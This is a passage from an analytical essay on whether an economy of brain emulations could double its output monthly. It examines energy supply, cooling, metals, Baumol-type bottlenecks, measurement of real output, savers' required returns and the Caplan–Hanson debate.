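Binder applies the same test to the whole economy in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, a sequel to his study of factories. He calculates how long each US industry would take to produce enough of its own output to replace its capital. Electricity generation, which still relies heavily on fossil fuels, takes 30 days. If the country ran on solar panels instead, electricity generation would take 1.6 years, longer than any other industry he lists. The shortest possible doubling time for the whole automated economy would then rise from about 7 months to 17. Making energy free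 would cut the fossil-fuelled economy's doubling time only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

Fossil fuels could power fast growth only briefly. Binder estimates that coal, oil and gas reserves contain a trillion tonnes of carbon, enough for roughly 60 years at the world's present rate of energy use. If energy use doubled every month, the reserves would last about nine months, and burning them would release enormous amounts of carbon dioxide. Nuclear power avoids these emissions, but Binder expects the long construction times of large plants to slow its expansion.

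### A grid built to multiply

Solar panels will probably keep getting better. According to Fraunhofer ISE, their energy payback time has fallen by 12.8% with each doubling of cumulative production over the past 24 years. At that rate, it would take about 15 more doublings to cut the payback time from one year to the 44 days needed for a monthly doubling. By then, panels of today's efficiency would cover nearly the whole Earth, oceans included, so a monthly doubling would require a different kind of panel.

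Most of the mass of today's solar panels is there to make them last. The module weighs 11.6 kilograms per square metre, two-thirds of which is glass, and its owner expects it to last at least 20 years. If the grid doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough. Binder's design is a thin plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, that robots would unroll over the ground and staple down. The power lines, converters and iron-air batteries also need to last only a year.

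Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, this system takes 0.90 megajoules to build for each watt it delivers. One watt is 86,400 joules a day, so the system takes 10.4 days to deliver the energy used to build it. Cables, converters and transmission towers account for nearly two-thirds of the construction energy, and the panel for about a sixth.

That figure covers the materials and the work of making them, but not the factories. Fast growth raises the factory's share of a panel's energy cost, just as it raises the factory's share of a robot's price, so the payback time rises with the growth rate. Binder's estimates imply

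g = 1 / (10.4 + 154g)

where g is the growth rate per day. The solution is 0.054, which doubles the grid in 13 days. Construction delays raise this to 16 days, and his other designs range from 9 to 23. Even if materials spent twelve days in transit at every stage, the doubling time would stay between about ten days and a month.

Energy alone therefore doesn't rule out Hanson's monthly doubling, though present power sources do. Nobody has built Binder's grid, which he designed with the help of the AI model Claude. It depends on solar cells that manufacturers don't yet mass-produce and on a battery catalyst that engineers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Binder also acknowledges that chips, robots and vehicles may be harder to multiply than the power supply, because they need longer supply chains.

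### Power for one emulation

The power that an em needs depends mostly on how much detail of the brain the computer has to model, and nobody knows how much is enough. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimate that a model that tracks when each neuron fires would need about 10^18 operations per second, one that follows electrical activity along each neuron's branches would need 10^22, and one that also includes the cell's chemistry would need 10^25. Participants in the workshop behind the roadmap mostly expected the required level of detail to fall within this range.

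The next table adds Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 operations per second for matching the brain's abilities by any method. It assumes the chip from Erdil and Besiroglu's example, which does 1.6 × 10^15 operations per second on 700 watts. Newer chips do better, but the improvement is small compared with the differences between rows.

| What the computer reproduces | Operations per second | Power at human speed | Number that 20 terawatts could run |
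|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's abilities, by any method | 10^15 | 440 watts | 46 billion |
| The firing of each neuron | 10^18 | 440 kilowatts | 46 million |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 4.4 gigawatts | 4,600 |
| Electrical activity and cell chemistry | 10^25 | 4.4 terawatts | 4 |

The world uses about 20 terawatts for all purposes. At the second level of detail, an em would use about $380,000 of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so few employers would want one. At the third, each em would need the output of several large power stations. Unless an em can run with much less detail than the roadmap suggests, energy would delay the start of an em economy until computers became far more efficient.

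There is plenty of room for improvement. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least

k × T × 0.693

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this *Landauer limit* is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The brain's 20 watts could pay for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, which is one of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that matching its abilities takes more than 10^21 operations per second. His argument doesn't cap what an emulation of the brain's cells might need.

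The chip in the example uses 150 million times the Landauer limit for each operation. But an operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits. If we assume it erases a thousand, efficiency could improve by a factor of about 150,000 before reaching the limit. At that limit, an em that tracks the firing of each neuron would run on 3 watts, one that models electrical activity within neurons on 29 kilowatts, and one that includes cell chemistry on 29 megawatts.

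The limit applies only to erasing information. A *reversible computer* keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it can avoid erasure and recover most of the energy it uses. The remaining loss gets smaller as the computer runs more slowly. If each operation takes time t, its cost is roughly

h × t + e/t

where h is the rent on the hardware and e depends on the price of energy and how much the device loses. Running more slowly saves energy but ties up more hardware. The cost is lowest when the two terms are equal, which agrees with Hanson's expectation that ems would spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling. He thinks ems on such hardware could use much less energy than a human brain at the same speed. So far, engineers have built only small prototypes.

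Reversible computing also changes how quickly ems get cheaper. Under this formula, hardware prices have to fall to a quarter to halve the total cost of running an em. If hardware prices halved every two years and nothing else improved, that cost would halve only every four years. In Hanson's growth model, this would lengthen the economy's doubling time from 18 months to nearly three years.

### Cooling a dense city

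Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Large blocks of hardware are especially hard to cool, because a block ten times as wide produces 1,000 times the heat but has only 100 times the surface. Spreading the computers out would make them easier to cool, but signals would take longer to travel between them. Hanson calculates that ems running at a thousand times human speed have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delays. He therefore expects most of them to live in a few dense cities.

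Hanson's solution is a branching network of pipes that fills about half a city's volume. Pumps could push in a slurry of ice and water and draw out nearly boiling water. A kilogram of slurry that is half ice absorbs about 590 kilojoules as it melts and warms, about 14 times as much as a kilogram of water that warms by ten degrees. A city of a billion ems at 440 watts each would need about 750 tonnes of slurry a second, roughly a third of the flow of the Rhine.

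Refrigeration takes energy too, and the hardware would have to work at close to 100°C, where the Landauer limit is about a quarter higher than at room temperature. The economy could meet these extra energy requirements and still grow by building more cities. But heat from every city must eventually leave the Earth, and the planet can radiate more heat into space only by getting warmer.

### Metals, chip inputs and land

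Binder also calculates how much of each element his solar grid would need. The table divides known reserves by these amounts to show how large a grid the reserves could supply if nobody used them for anything else. Reserves are deposits that miners can extract profitably today.

| Element | Largest grid from known reserves | Doublings from 20 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 60 terawatts | 1.6 |
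| Iodine | 70 terawatts | 1.8 |
| Tin | 490 terawatts | 4.6 |
| Nickel | 540 terawatts | 4.8 |
| Copper | 1,100 terawatts | 5.8 |
| Iron | 3,200 terawatts | 7.3 |

Some of these limits could be avoided. Seawater contains a great deal of iodine, and other cell designs should work without caesium. Copper may be a harder problem than Binder suggests. On his figures, even known resources, including deposits too costly to mine today, would run out at about 1,700 terawatts, while panels on all land would deliver about 6,000. Yet he writes that copper would run short only after panels covered most of the land. Aluminium can replace copper in many cables, though, and the metal in a grid that lasts one year would then become available for recycling.

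In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought doubts that resources would stop growth. Shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined poorer ores. A capable worker can also be made mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, as the human body is. The historical argument is weaker for very fast growth, since past economies usually had decades to adapt and this one would have months.

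The speed of mining could limit growth more than the amount of metal in the ground. A 1,000-terawatt grid needs 884 million tonnes of copper, or 38 years of output at the present rate of about 23 million tonnes a year. Miners process roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and their trucks, crushers and smelters would have to multiply as fast as the rest of the economy.

Chips are made mostly of silicon, one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust. The hard part is purifying it and supplying the special gases and chemicals that chip plants consume. A plentiful material can also be impractical if its crystals grow too slowly. Binder's converters use ordinary silicon because silicon carbide, the better material, grows too slowly for an economy that doubles in weeks. As a result, each converter needs a magnetic core about 2.7 times as heavy.

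Land would not limit the first ems. Ten billion of them at 440 watts each would need about 110,000 square kilometres of Binder's panels in a sunny place, an area the size of Bulgaria. But at 440 kilowatts each, the same number would need nearly three-quarters of Earth's land.

### How many doublings are left?

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much power as people use. If the energy needed per unit of output stays the same, output can double 12.6 times before it needs all of that sunlight. Forethought similarly estimates that energy use could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, or 10 to 13 doublings. The actual limit on solar power is lower, because panels waste most of the light and land is also needed for forests, farms and homes.

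Power from nuclear plants, fossil fuels or satellites would face a different limit, because it adds heat that the Earth would not otherwise have absorbed. If people limited this extra heat to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the limit would be 1,200 terawatts, or 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That much heat is about 60% of the extra heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and it would eventually warm the planet by nearly 2°C. Each further doubling of energy use would roughly double the warming. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

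| Ceiling on energy use | Doublings left | Time at monthly doubling | Time at yearly doubling | Time at 18-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra heat of 1% of sunlight (1,200 terawatts) | 5.9 | 6 months | 6 years | 9 years |
| Panels on all land (6,000 terawatts) | 8.2 | 8 months | 8 years | 12 years |
| All absorbed sunlight (120,000 terawatts) | 12.6 | 13 months | 13 years | 19 years |

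The 1% limit is a choice, and ems in cooled buildings might prefer a higher one. But a limit a hundred times as high would add fewer than seven doublings. If ems started with a small share of the world's energy and took over the rest, their number could also double several more times than the table allows, though total output would grow less than the em population.

Getting more output from each joule would lengthen these times, but how much depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. Suppose output per joule doubles every two years. If total output doubles every 18 months, energy use doubles every six years and takes about 75 years to reach the level of absorbed sunlight. If total output doubles every month, the same efficiency gains delay that point by about two weeks.

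A gain of that kind is plausible for computing, where closing the 150,000-fold gap to the Landauer limit would provide 17 doublings. It is much less plausible for heavy industry. Binder reports that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, and that this ratio has barely changed in decades. If half of all energy went into making and moving things, even computers that used no power would free only enough energy for one more doubling with the same mix of output. Growth beyond that would have to come mainly from more thinking.

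Hanson's expected era of a year or two is therefore about as long as monthly doubling could last on Earth. After one year, the economy would use about two-thirds of all the sunlight Earth absorbs if each unit of output took as much energy as it does today. A second year would require output per joule to rise about 2,800-fold.

Expanding into space would raise the limit on growth, but not for long if energy use doubled every month. Energy use would reach the Sun's total output, about 19 trillion times the present level, after 44 doublings, or less than four years. Hanson also expects fast ems to have little interest in space travel, because a six-month trip to Mars would feel like 500 years to an em running at a thousand times human speed.

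## Which slow tasks would hold the economy back?

An economy that can copy its workers and build its own machines still needs some things it can't make more of, such as land, the company of a living person, and the weeks that concrete takes to harden. If nothing can replace them, adding more of everything else eventually stops raising output.

### The Baumol effect

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often take a shrinking share of spending, while industries that improve slowly take a growing one. Food became cheap, but people did not eat proportionally more of it, so a larger share of their money went to things like teaching and nursing. As the slow industries become a larger part of the economy, its growth rate falls towards theirs, which is called the *Baumol effect*.

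Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built the effect into a model of automation. Output depends on many tasks, and people do each task until machines take it over. If β is the fraction of tasks that machines do, K is capital and L is human labour, then

Y = A × [β × (K/β)^ρ + (1−β) × (L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K/β is the capital on each automated task, and L/(1−β) is the labour on each of the others. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1−ρ), which is below 1 because the model makes ρ negative. As capital grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, and output comes to depend only on the tasks that people still do.

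In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Almost every task is eventually automated, yet growth settles at about 2% a year and people still earn two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks they have left are essential and machines can't do them more cheaply.

In an em economy, labour is no longer the scarce input. The same mathematics applies to whatever investors still can't multiply.

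### A fixed input worth 5% of costs

Let F be the amount of an input that nobody can increase, and let X be everything else, including ems, tools and buildings. Suppose that F accounts for 5% of costs at the start and that the elasticity between F and X is 0.5. If we measure everything as a multiple of its starting value, then

1/Y = 0.05/F + 0.95/X

| All other inputs | Output | Fixed input's share of costs |
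|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.9 times | 10% |
| 10 times | 6.9 times | 34% |
| 100 times | 16.8 times | 84% |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 times | 98% |

Output can never exceed 20 times its starting level, or 4.3 doublings, however many workers the economy copies. If the other inputs doubled every month, output would be about 15 times as high after six months and would hardly rise after that. In practice growth would fade sooner, because some output has to be used to produce the other inputs. The last column shows the Baumol effect, in which nearly all spending ends up going to the scarce input.

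For any elasticity σ below 1, the ceiling on output is

(1 / starting share)^(σ/(1−σ))

| Starting share of the fixed input | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 times | 100 times | 46,000 times |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 1,100 times |
| 25% | 1.8 times | 4 times | 25 times |

With a 5% share, a year of monthly doubling requires an elasticity of at least 0.74, and two years require at least 0.85.

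If the elasticity is 1, the ceiling disappears and output can keep rising, with the slightly diminishing returns described earlier. If it is above 1, the economy can do without the fixed input, and output eventually grows almost as fast as if that input did not matter.

A fixed input limits how large output can get. If the scarce input instead grows slowly, or engineers steadily learn to get more out of it, that limit rises at the same rate. If the input improves by 3% a year, output could still jump nearly 20-fold, but would then grow by only 3% a year.

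### How strong are the weak links?

Estimates of the elasticity differ enough to change the answer. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call essential tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. The studies they cite put the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to costs by switching a task from people to machines. This switching makes capital and labour look easier to interchange than tasks are.

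They also point to computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from around 4.3% in about 2000 to 3.0%. This is what one would expect if computing were a poor substitute for everything else.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth since then, even if the machines they already had kept improving. But they estimated how fast businesses automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". In their baseline, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If businesses automated at half the speed of ChatGPT's estimate, that lower bound drops to 0.1 points.

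In their model, cognitive work makes up a third of today's GDP. If ems without robot bodies could do all of that work, in unlimited amounts, output would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3 and by half with an elasticity of 0.5, so it would not double even once in either case. The calculation leaves out any gain from office workers moving into physical jobs, but it suggests that robot bodies could matter as much to growth as emulated minds.

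For AI, Jones and Tonetti project growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, they project that income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. The dates depend on the version of the paper and the scenario. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes a date for a detectable explosion of some time after 2100. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% in 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

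That dispute largely doesn't apply to emulations. Charles Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. An em could make that decision as well as the person it was copied from. AI may remove cognitive weak links one at a time over decades, whereas a cheap and accurate emulation would remove nearly all of them at once. We can therefore learn little about ems from the projected dates for AI, but the formula for the ceiling still applies to anything ems can't supply.

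### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) looked for signs that information was already replacing other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution between information capital and everything else is above 1, rapid progress in computing should eventually accelerate the whole economy. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. If the elasticity is below 1, better computers eventually stop mattering.

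He tested consumer demand first, using US spending on 89 categories of goods and services since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as Baumol would predict. The resulting drag on growth was only about 0.1% a year. Information technology was a partial exception, since its share rose while its prices fell.

Nordhaus then applied six tests to production, with a singularity defined as growth of more than 20% a year.

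| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but it would reach the critical 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but the critical level is over a century away |
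| Hidden gains from computing show up in other industries | No |

These results are good evidence that the US economy was not drifting towards explosive growth by about 2014, but weaker evidence about ems. Nordhaus's model counts every input except information capital as labour, which grows slowly, whereas ems would make labour grow quickly. He recognises that going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none removes the need for pilots. Trends measured while production still needs human workers can't show how the economy would respond if they were no longer needed.

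### What ems could not speed up

A task that improves slowly becomes a bottleneck only if investors can't add more of what it requires. Aghion and colleagues contrast computers, which have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, with power stations, whose efficiency is close to thermodynamic limits. But an economy that can double its number of power stations doesn't need more efficient ones, at least until it runs into the limits on energy. Aghion and colleagues accept that growth could continue if machines can do the remaining tasks cheaply.

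Customers value some services because a human performs them. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of chess, where computers play far better than people, but audiences still want to watch human champions. Jones and Tonetti list other tasks that may stay human for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal or rewiring an old building. Ems with suitable bodies could do the rewiring and the negotiating. An em of a gifted nurse would have the nurse's skill and patience, so nursing would stay human only if patients insisted on human nurses.

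Because the number of people is nearly fixed, human-only services limit the level of output. The limit is looser than in the worked example, because people who lose other jobs can move into these services. If 5% of today's work must stay human and everyone moves into it, 20 times as many people will do it. With an elasticity of 0.5, this raises the ceiling on output from 20 to 400 times its present level.

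Erdil and Besiroglu include this effect in their figures. In their most pessimistic case, with a quarter of tasks reserved for people and an elasticity of one-third, output can still rise eightfold. With 5% to 10% of tasks reserved and an elasticity of about 0.7, which they find more realistic, it can rise 3,200 to 36,000 times. The share of tasks and the elasticity are both guesses, and some people who lose office jobs would be unable or unwilling to do the work reserved for people, such as playing top-level chess or working in a kindergarten.

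The ceiling also applies mainly to what human customers consume. Ems might be content with other ems as teachers and performers, and fast ems would have little choice, because an hour-long human concert would feel about six weeks long to an em running at a thousand times human speed. Total output could therefore keep growing after human consumption had levelled off. Hanson's 27-month variant, in which some jobs stay human, has no ceiling because the elasticity in it is 1.

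Processes with a fixed duration work differently. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach the strength that engineers normally design for, and wheat takes about four months to ripen. But builders can pour any number of slabs at the same time, so the waiting limits how fast output grows and not how large it can get. If one round of production takes time T and returns m times everything that went into it, then

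doubling time = T / log₂(m)

For output to double every month, a process that takes three months has to return eight times its inputs. A wheat field may return 40 times the seed, so seed could in principle double in less than a month, even though the crop takes months to grow. Industry as a whole returns much less and, by Binder's figures, would take roughly six months to a year to produce twice its inputs, even if people consumed nothing.

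Experiments can be a tighter constraint, because researchers often need one result before they can design the next test. Suppose that each new version of a material takes six months to test and is 20% better than the last. The material can then improve by at most 44% a year, however many researchers work on it. An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience a one-month experiment as about 83 years. Ems would therefore have a strong incentive to use simulations, find quicker tests or try many versions at once. Experiments that can't be shortened limit how fast technology improves, but the economy can keep copying workers and machines in the meantime.

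Learning what earlier researchers found also takes time, and it takes longer as knowledge accumulates. Aghion and colleagues suggest that AI might avoid this problem by taking in far more knowledge than a person can. Ems would avoid only part of it, because copying a trained em removes the need to train each copy but doesn't increase how much any one em can learn.

Transport is another fixed delay. A container ship takes about a month to sail from China to northern Europe. Shipyards can build more ships, so the distance doesn't cap the level of trade. But if factories doubled their output every month, customers would receive only half as much as the factories were sending out. With five such voyages in a supply chain, they would receive one thirty-second as much. Firms could avoid most of this loss by moving closer together. At the same growth rate, a one-day delivery would reduce what customers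 receive by only about 2%. Ems can travel as files, but mines can't move, so bulky ores would still have to travel.

Land limits how large output can get. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, so the built-up area could double about six times. If land accounted for 5% of costs, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, building on all of it would raise the ceiling on output growth from 20-fold to about 1,300-fold, or a little over ten doublings. Taller buildings would raise the ceiling further, while farms, forests and solar panels would compete for the same space. If output doubled every month, land could therefore become the main constraint within a year.

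There may also be bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate the chance of one from history. Growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 since farming began, and in that time one major new bottleneck appeared, when population stopped rising with output. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance of another before growth speeds up tenfold, the increase that Hanson's 18-month figure requires. A doubling time of one month requires a larger increase, and the same rule gives about 60%. An estimate based on a single event can't be precise, and Erdil and Besiroglu think the chance that such a bottleneck blocks explosive growth is well below 40%.

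### Does full automation remove the bottleneck?

The usual reply to the Baumol effect is that it depends on some tasks staying slow, so it ends when machines can do every task. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, because each one holds back everything else. If machines took over tasks at a steady rate, growth would be modest at first and extremely fast near the end. A very long transition could spread out the gains, since a 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years is only about 12% growth a year. But Erdil and Besiroglu think even 30 to 40 years would be unusually slow.

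The same conclusion follows from Davidson's argument that machines would restore the feedback between output and research. It also follows from the model of Aghion and colleagues, in which growth accelerates once machines do every task and technology keeps improving.

This reply is stronger for ems than for most kinds of AI, because an em can do whatever the original person could. But it applies only to labour bottlenecks. More ems can't create land, shorten a voyage or satisfy a customer who insists on dealing with a human.

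Nearly full automation may not be enough for explosive growth either. In Jones and Tonetti's model, an economy grows explosively if machines eventually do every task. If 5% of tasks stay human forever, it gets a large one-time gain and then grows only as fast as people improve at those tasks. When the automated share of tasks keeps approaching 100% but never reaches it, the model can produce either result. If ems had good minds but clumsy or expensive bodies, a few kinds of manual work could be the tasks that remain human.

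Output also depends on the number of ems, because being able to do a task adds little until there are enough workers to do it on a large scale. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added only nine times the present amount of work to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even if every task were automated.

A ceiling doesn't have to rule out explosive growth. A 20-fold rise over ten years is growth of 35% a year, above the usual threshold for explosive growth. At Hanson's 18-month doubling time, reaching a 20-fold ceiling would take about six and a half years, longer than he expects the em era to last. At monthly doubling, it would take just over four months.

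### What would the statistics show?

All of these forecasts are for real output, which is output adjusted for price changes. Different methods of adjustment give similar results when prices and quantities change gradually, but they could give vastly different results in an em economy.

Suppose people spend half their money on haircuts and half on computing, and then computing becomes 100 times as plentiful while the number of haircuts stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, computing becomes 10,000 times cheaper relative to haircuts, and its share of spending falls from half to 1%. Measured growth depends on which prices statisticians use to add the two together.

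| Prices used to value output | Real output after the change |
|---|---|
| Old prices | 50.5 times |
| New prices | 1.01 times |
| Geometric mean of those two results | 7.1 times |
| Prices updated continuously | 2.0 times |

All four figures are calculated from the same haircuts and computers. The old prices give computing far too much weight once it is abundant, and the new prices give it almost none. US statisticians use the geometric mean for each pair of neighbouring periods and then chain the results. Their method would give a figure close to 2 if the change happened gradually over many periods, but growth of about sevenfold if it all happened between one survey and the next.

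The continuous figure is preferable because, as Erdil and Besiroglu show, it rises in exact proportion to how well off consumers are when their elasticity is constant. In the example, people with 100 times the computing and no extra haircuts are about as well off as if they had twice as much of both.

Real output could therefore grow slowly while the production of chips, robots and ems doubled every month. Erdil and Besiroglu note that energy use and military strength could also grow explosively even if world product did not. Coey (2025) argues that even if the Baumol effect keeps total growth weak, large parts of the economy could change radically and living standards could rise a lot.

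New products are also hard to measure because they have no old price to compare with. Statistical agencies are often slow to include them, and surveys may be too infrequent to catch a short burst of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu expect agencies to adapt, and think such errors are unlikely to hide explosive growth. They cite an estimate that counting free digital content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. This suggests that the omission mattered little in the recent past, but statisticians have never had to measure an economy whose mix of goods changed completely within a year.

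Statisticians would also have to decide whether ems count as consumers. The electricity an em runs on counts towards output as consumption if the em is a person, but is subtracted as a cost of production if the em is equipment. Suppose ems earn two-thirds of all income and spend half their earnings on energy and cooling. Treating them as equipment would then make measured output about a third lower, even though they would be doing the same work.

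## Would savers, lawmakers and voters allow such growth?

Even if ems, factories and power stations could all multiply within months, the economy would grow that fast only if their owners kept reinvesting what they earned and governments let them build.

### The return savers would require

People who save give up spending now so that they can spend more later. Someone who expects to be far richer next year gains little from having even more then, so it takes a high return to make that person wait. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, writes this as

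r = p + a × g

where r is the return savers require, p is the rate at which they discount the future, g is the growth rate of their consumption, and a measures how fast extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. Hanson sets p at 3% a year and a at 1, and argues that evolution would have favoured such values. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use the same reasoning to argue that people who expected a boom from advanced AI would save less, which would push up real interest rates.

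Output grows at the rate of return, r, multiplied by the share of that return that people reinvest. If investors receive the whole return, they must reinvest a share equal to the growth rate of output divided by r. The table uses Hanson's values, with population growth of 1.4% a year. It also uses his definition of saving, which includes education and training.

| Output doubles every | Return savers require, per year | Share of the return they must reinvest |
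|---|---|---|
| 20 years (Hanson's figures for 1995) | 5% | 68% |
| 15 years | 6% | 74% |
| 18 months | 48% | 97% |
| 1 month | 833% | 99.8% |

At a return of 833% a year, capital earns back its own value in 44 days. Owners with these preferences would reinvest 99.8% of that income without becoming any more patient than they are now. In every row, they spend the same 1.6 cents a year for each dollar of capital they hold.

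A higher value of a makes monthly doubling much harder. With a at 2, savers would reinvest only half the return, and capital would have to earn 1,664% a year, or its own value every 22 days. Binder's highest growth rate for automated factories, 138% a year with no stops, is also the highest return they could earn if all capital had to grow together, and it is far too low in either case.

Hanson's 18-month model would also require much more saving. It assumes only that investors demand a constant return while growth is steady. With the preferences above, investment would rise from about 40% of output before machine workers arrive to about three-quarters.

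These figures change if investors don't receive exactly what their projects produce. Hanson assumes, somewhat arbitrarily, that they keep half, because others can copy improvements for free. For output to double monthly, projects would then have to return about 1,670% in total, and investors would reinvest half of that. Growth would be slower if investors instead gained 10% more than their projects added to output, because part of their profit came at other people's expense. Output could then grow by at most 16% a year, even if they reinvested everything. Hanson admits that nobody knows the true ratio of investors' gains to added output well.

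Savers also have to believe that they will keep their wealth. In his first review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, Caplan points out that ems living through thousands of years in one calendar year would have many chances to seize human property. If each em generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing it, he calculates, the yearly risk would be around 40%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, but a 40% yearly risk would add about 50 percentage points to the annual return savers require. That would double the required return if the economy doubled every 18 months, but barely change it if the economy doubled every month.

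Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when Chow and colleagues wrote in 2023, so investors either didn't expect explosive growth in that period or were badly underestimating it.

### Raising the return on the worst investment

In the 1998 essay, Hanson concluded that a single technology was unlikely to cause very fast growth. Few investors, he argued, hold a long-term right to a good project, so competitors race to be first. They start as soon as they expect an ordinary return, even if everyone would gain more by waiting. Microsoft's control of PC operating systems gave it very profitable investments, for example, but many companies had already spent heavily in the race for that position. Such races use up most of the extra profit, so a technology that makes some projects far more productive may leave the growth rate unchanged. To raise growth a lot, a technology has to raise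 the return on the worst project still worth funding, which means improving almost every kind of capital.

Most technologies improve only a few parts of the economy. In Hanson's example, if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would gain little at first, since consumers pay mostly for delivery. Similarly, computers were getting cheaper quickly, but companies still had to train people who understood both the machines and the business.

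Hanson allowed that some future technology might pass this test, and he soon proposed one. He dated the essay 30 March 1998, and on 30 September he announced the formal model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998), in which machines that replace workers could easily raise growth tenfold or more. His 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum explains why such machines could pass the test. Most income in rich countries goes to wages, and much of the rest pays for labour indirectly. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, which was less than 10% of the US economy.

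Replacing labour comes much closer to passing the test than anything the essay considered, because nearly every project employs people and copying removes the training costs that held computers back. But the essay also lists land, raw materials and regulatory approval as possible bottlenecks. An em could prepare a planning application overnight, but the project would still need the planning authority's approval.

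### Caplan's objections and Hanson's replies

In his first review, published in June 2016, Caplan calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He sees some appeal in Hanson's argument from manufacturing, which starts with 3D printers that can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. Caplan replies that real economies have hundreds of bottlenecks. He argues that zoning alone could be enough to prevent such fast growth, that even the most welcoming governments impose many rules, and that natural resources and good locations are scarce. If ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual speed.

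He sees no appeal at all in the argument from earlier jumps in growth. He writes that almost all fantastic claims are false, so monthly doubling starts with a probability near zero, and that two flimsy arguments can't raise it much. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate, which would make the economy double every seven or eight years.

Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same reasoning would have ruled out farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He expects regulation to delay the em economy too, and says the book is mainly about what happens afterwards. He also doubts that every government would keep its obstacles in place when removing them might let one city or nation dominate the world. He thinks Caplan's near-zero probability comes from intuition, and that people relying on intuition in 1850 would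 have been just as dismissive of manned flight.

In his rejoinder to Hanson, Caplan notes that people had already flown by 1850. His main answer is that doubling the economy every month would mean overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He thinks a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling would be a generous estimate even if ems existed. He adds that Hanson applies growth theory to a situation it was never designed for, and that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree. Hanson's summary, *Caplan Debate Status*, still relies on growth models and the two earlier jumps in growth.

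Past transitions show that bottlenecks don't always prevent a large jump in growth. They are much weaker evidence that bottlenecks would ease fast enough for the economy to double every month. Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum that the change to farming took a few millennia and the change to industry a few centuries. If the next transition also took less time than the old economy took to double, people would have under 15 years to replace institutions that earlier societies changed over many generations.

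Caplan's probability is no better supported. To raise a one-in-a-million chance to 10%, Hanson would need evidence about 110,000 times as likely if his claim were true as if it were false, and he has nothing that strong. But Caplan bases the one-in-a-million figure on how outlandish the claim sounds. Someone who started from how often growth has sped up enormously would choose a much higher figure. Caplan also cited no poll for his 95%, and the survey of growth experts that Davidson used didn't ask about machine workers.

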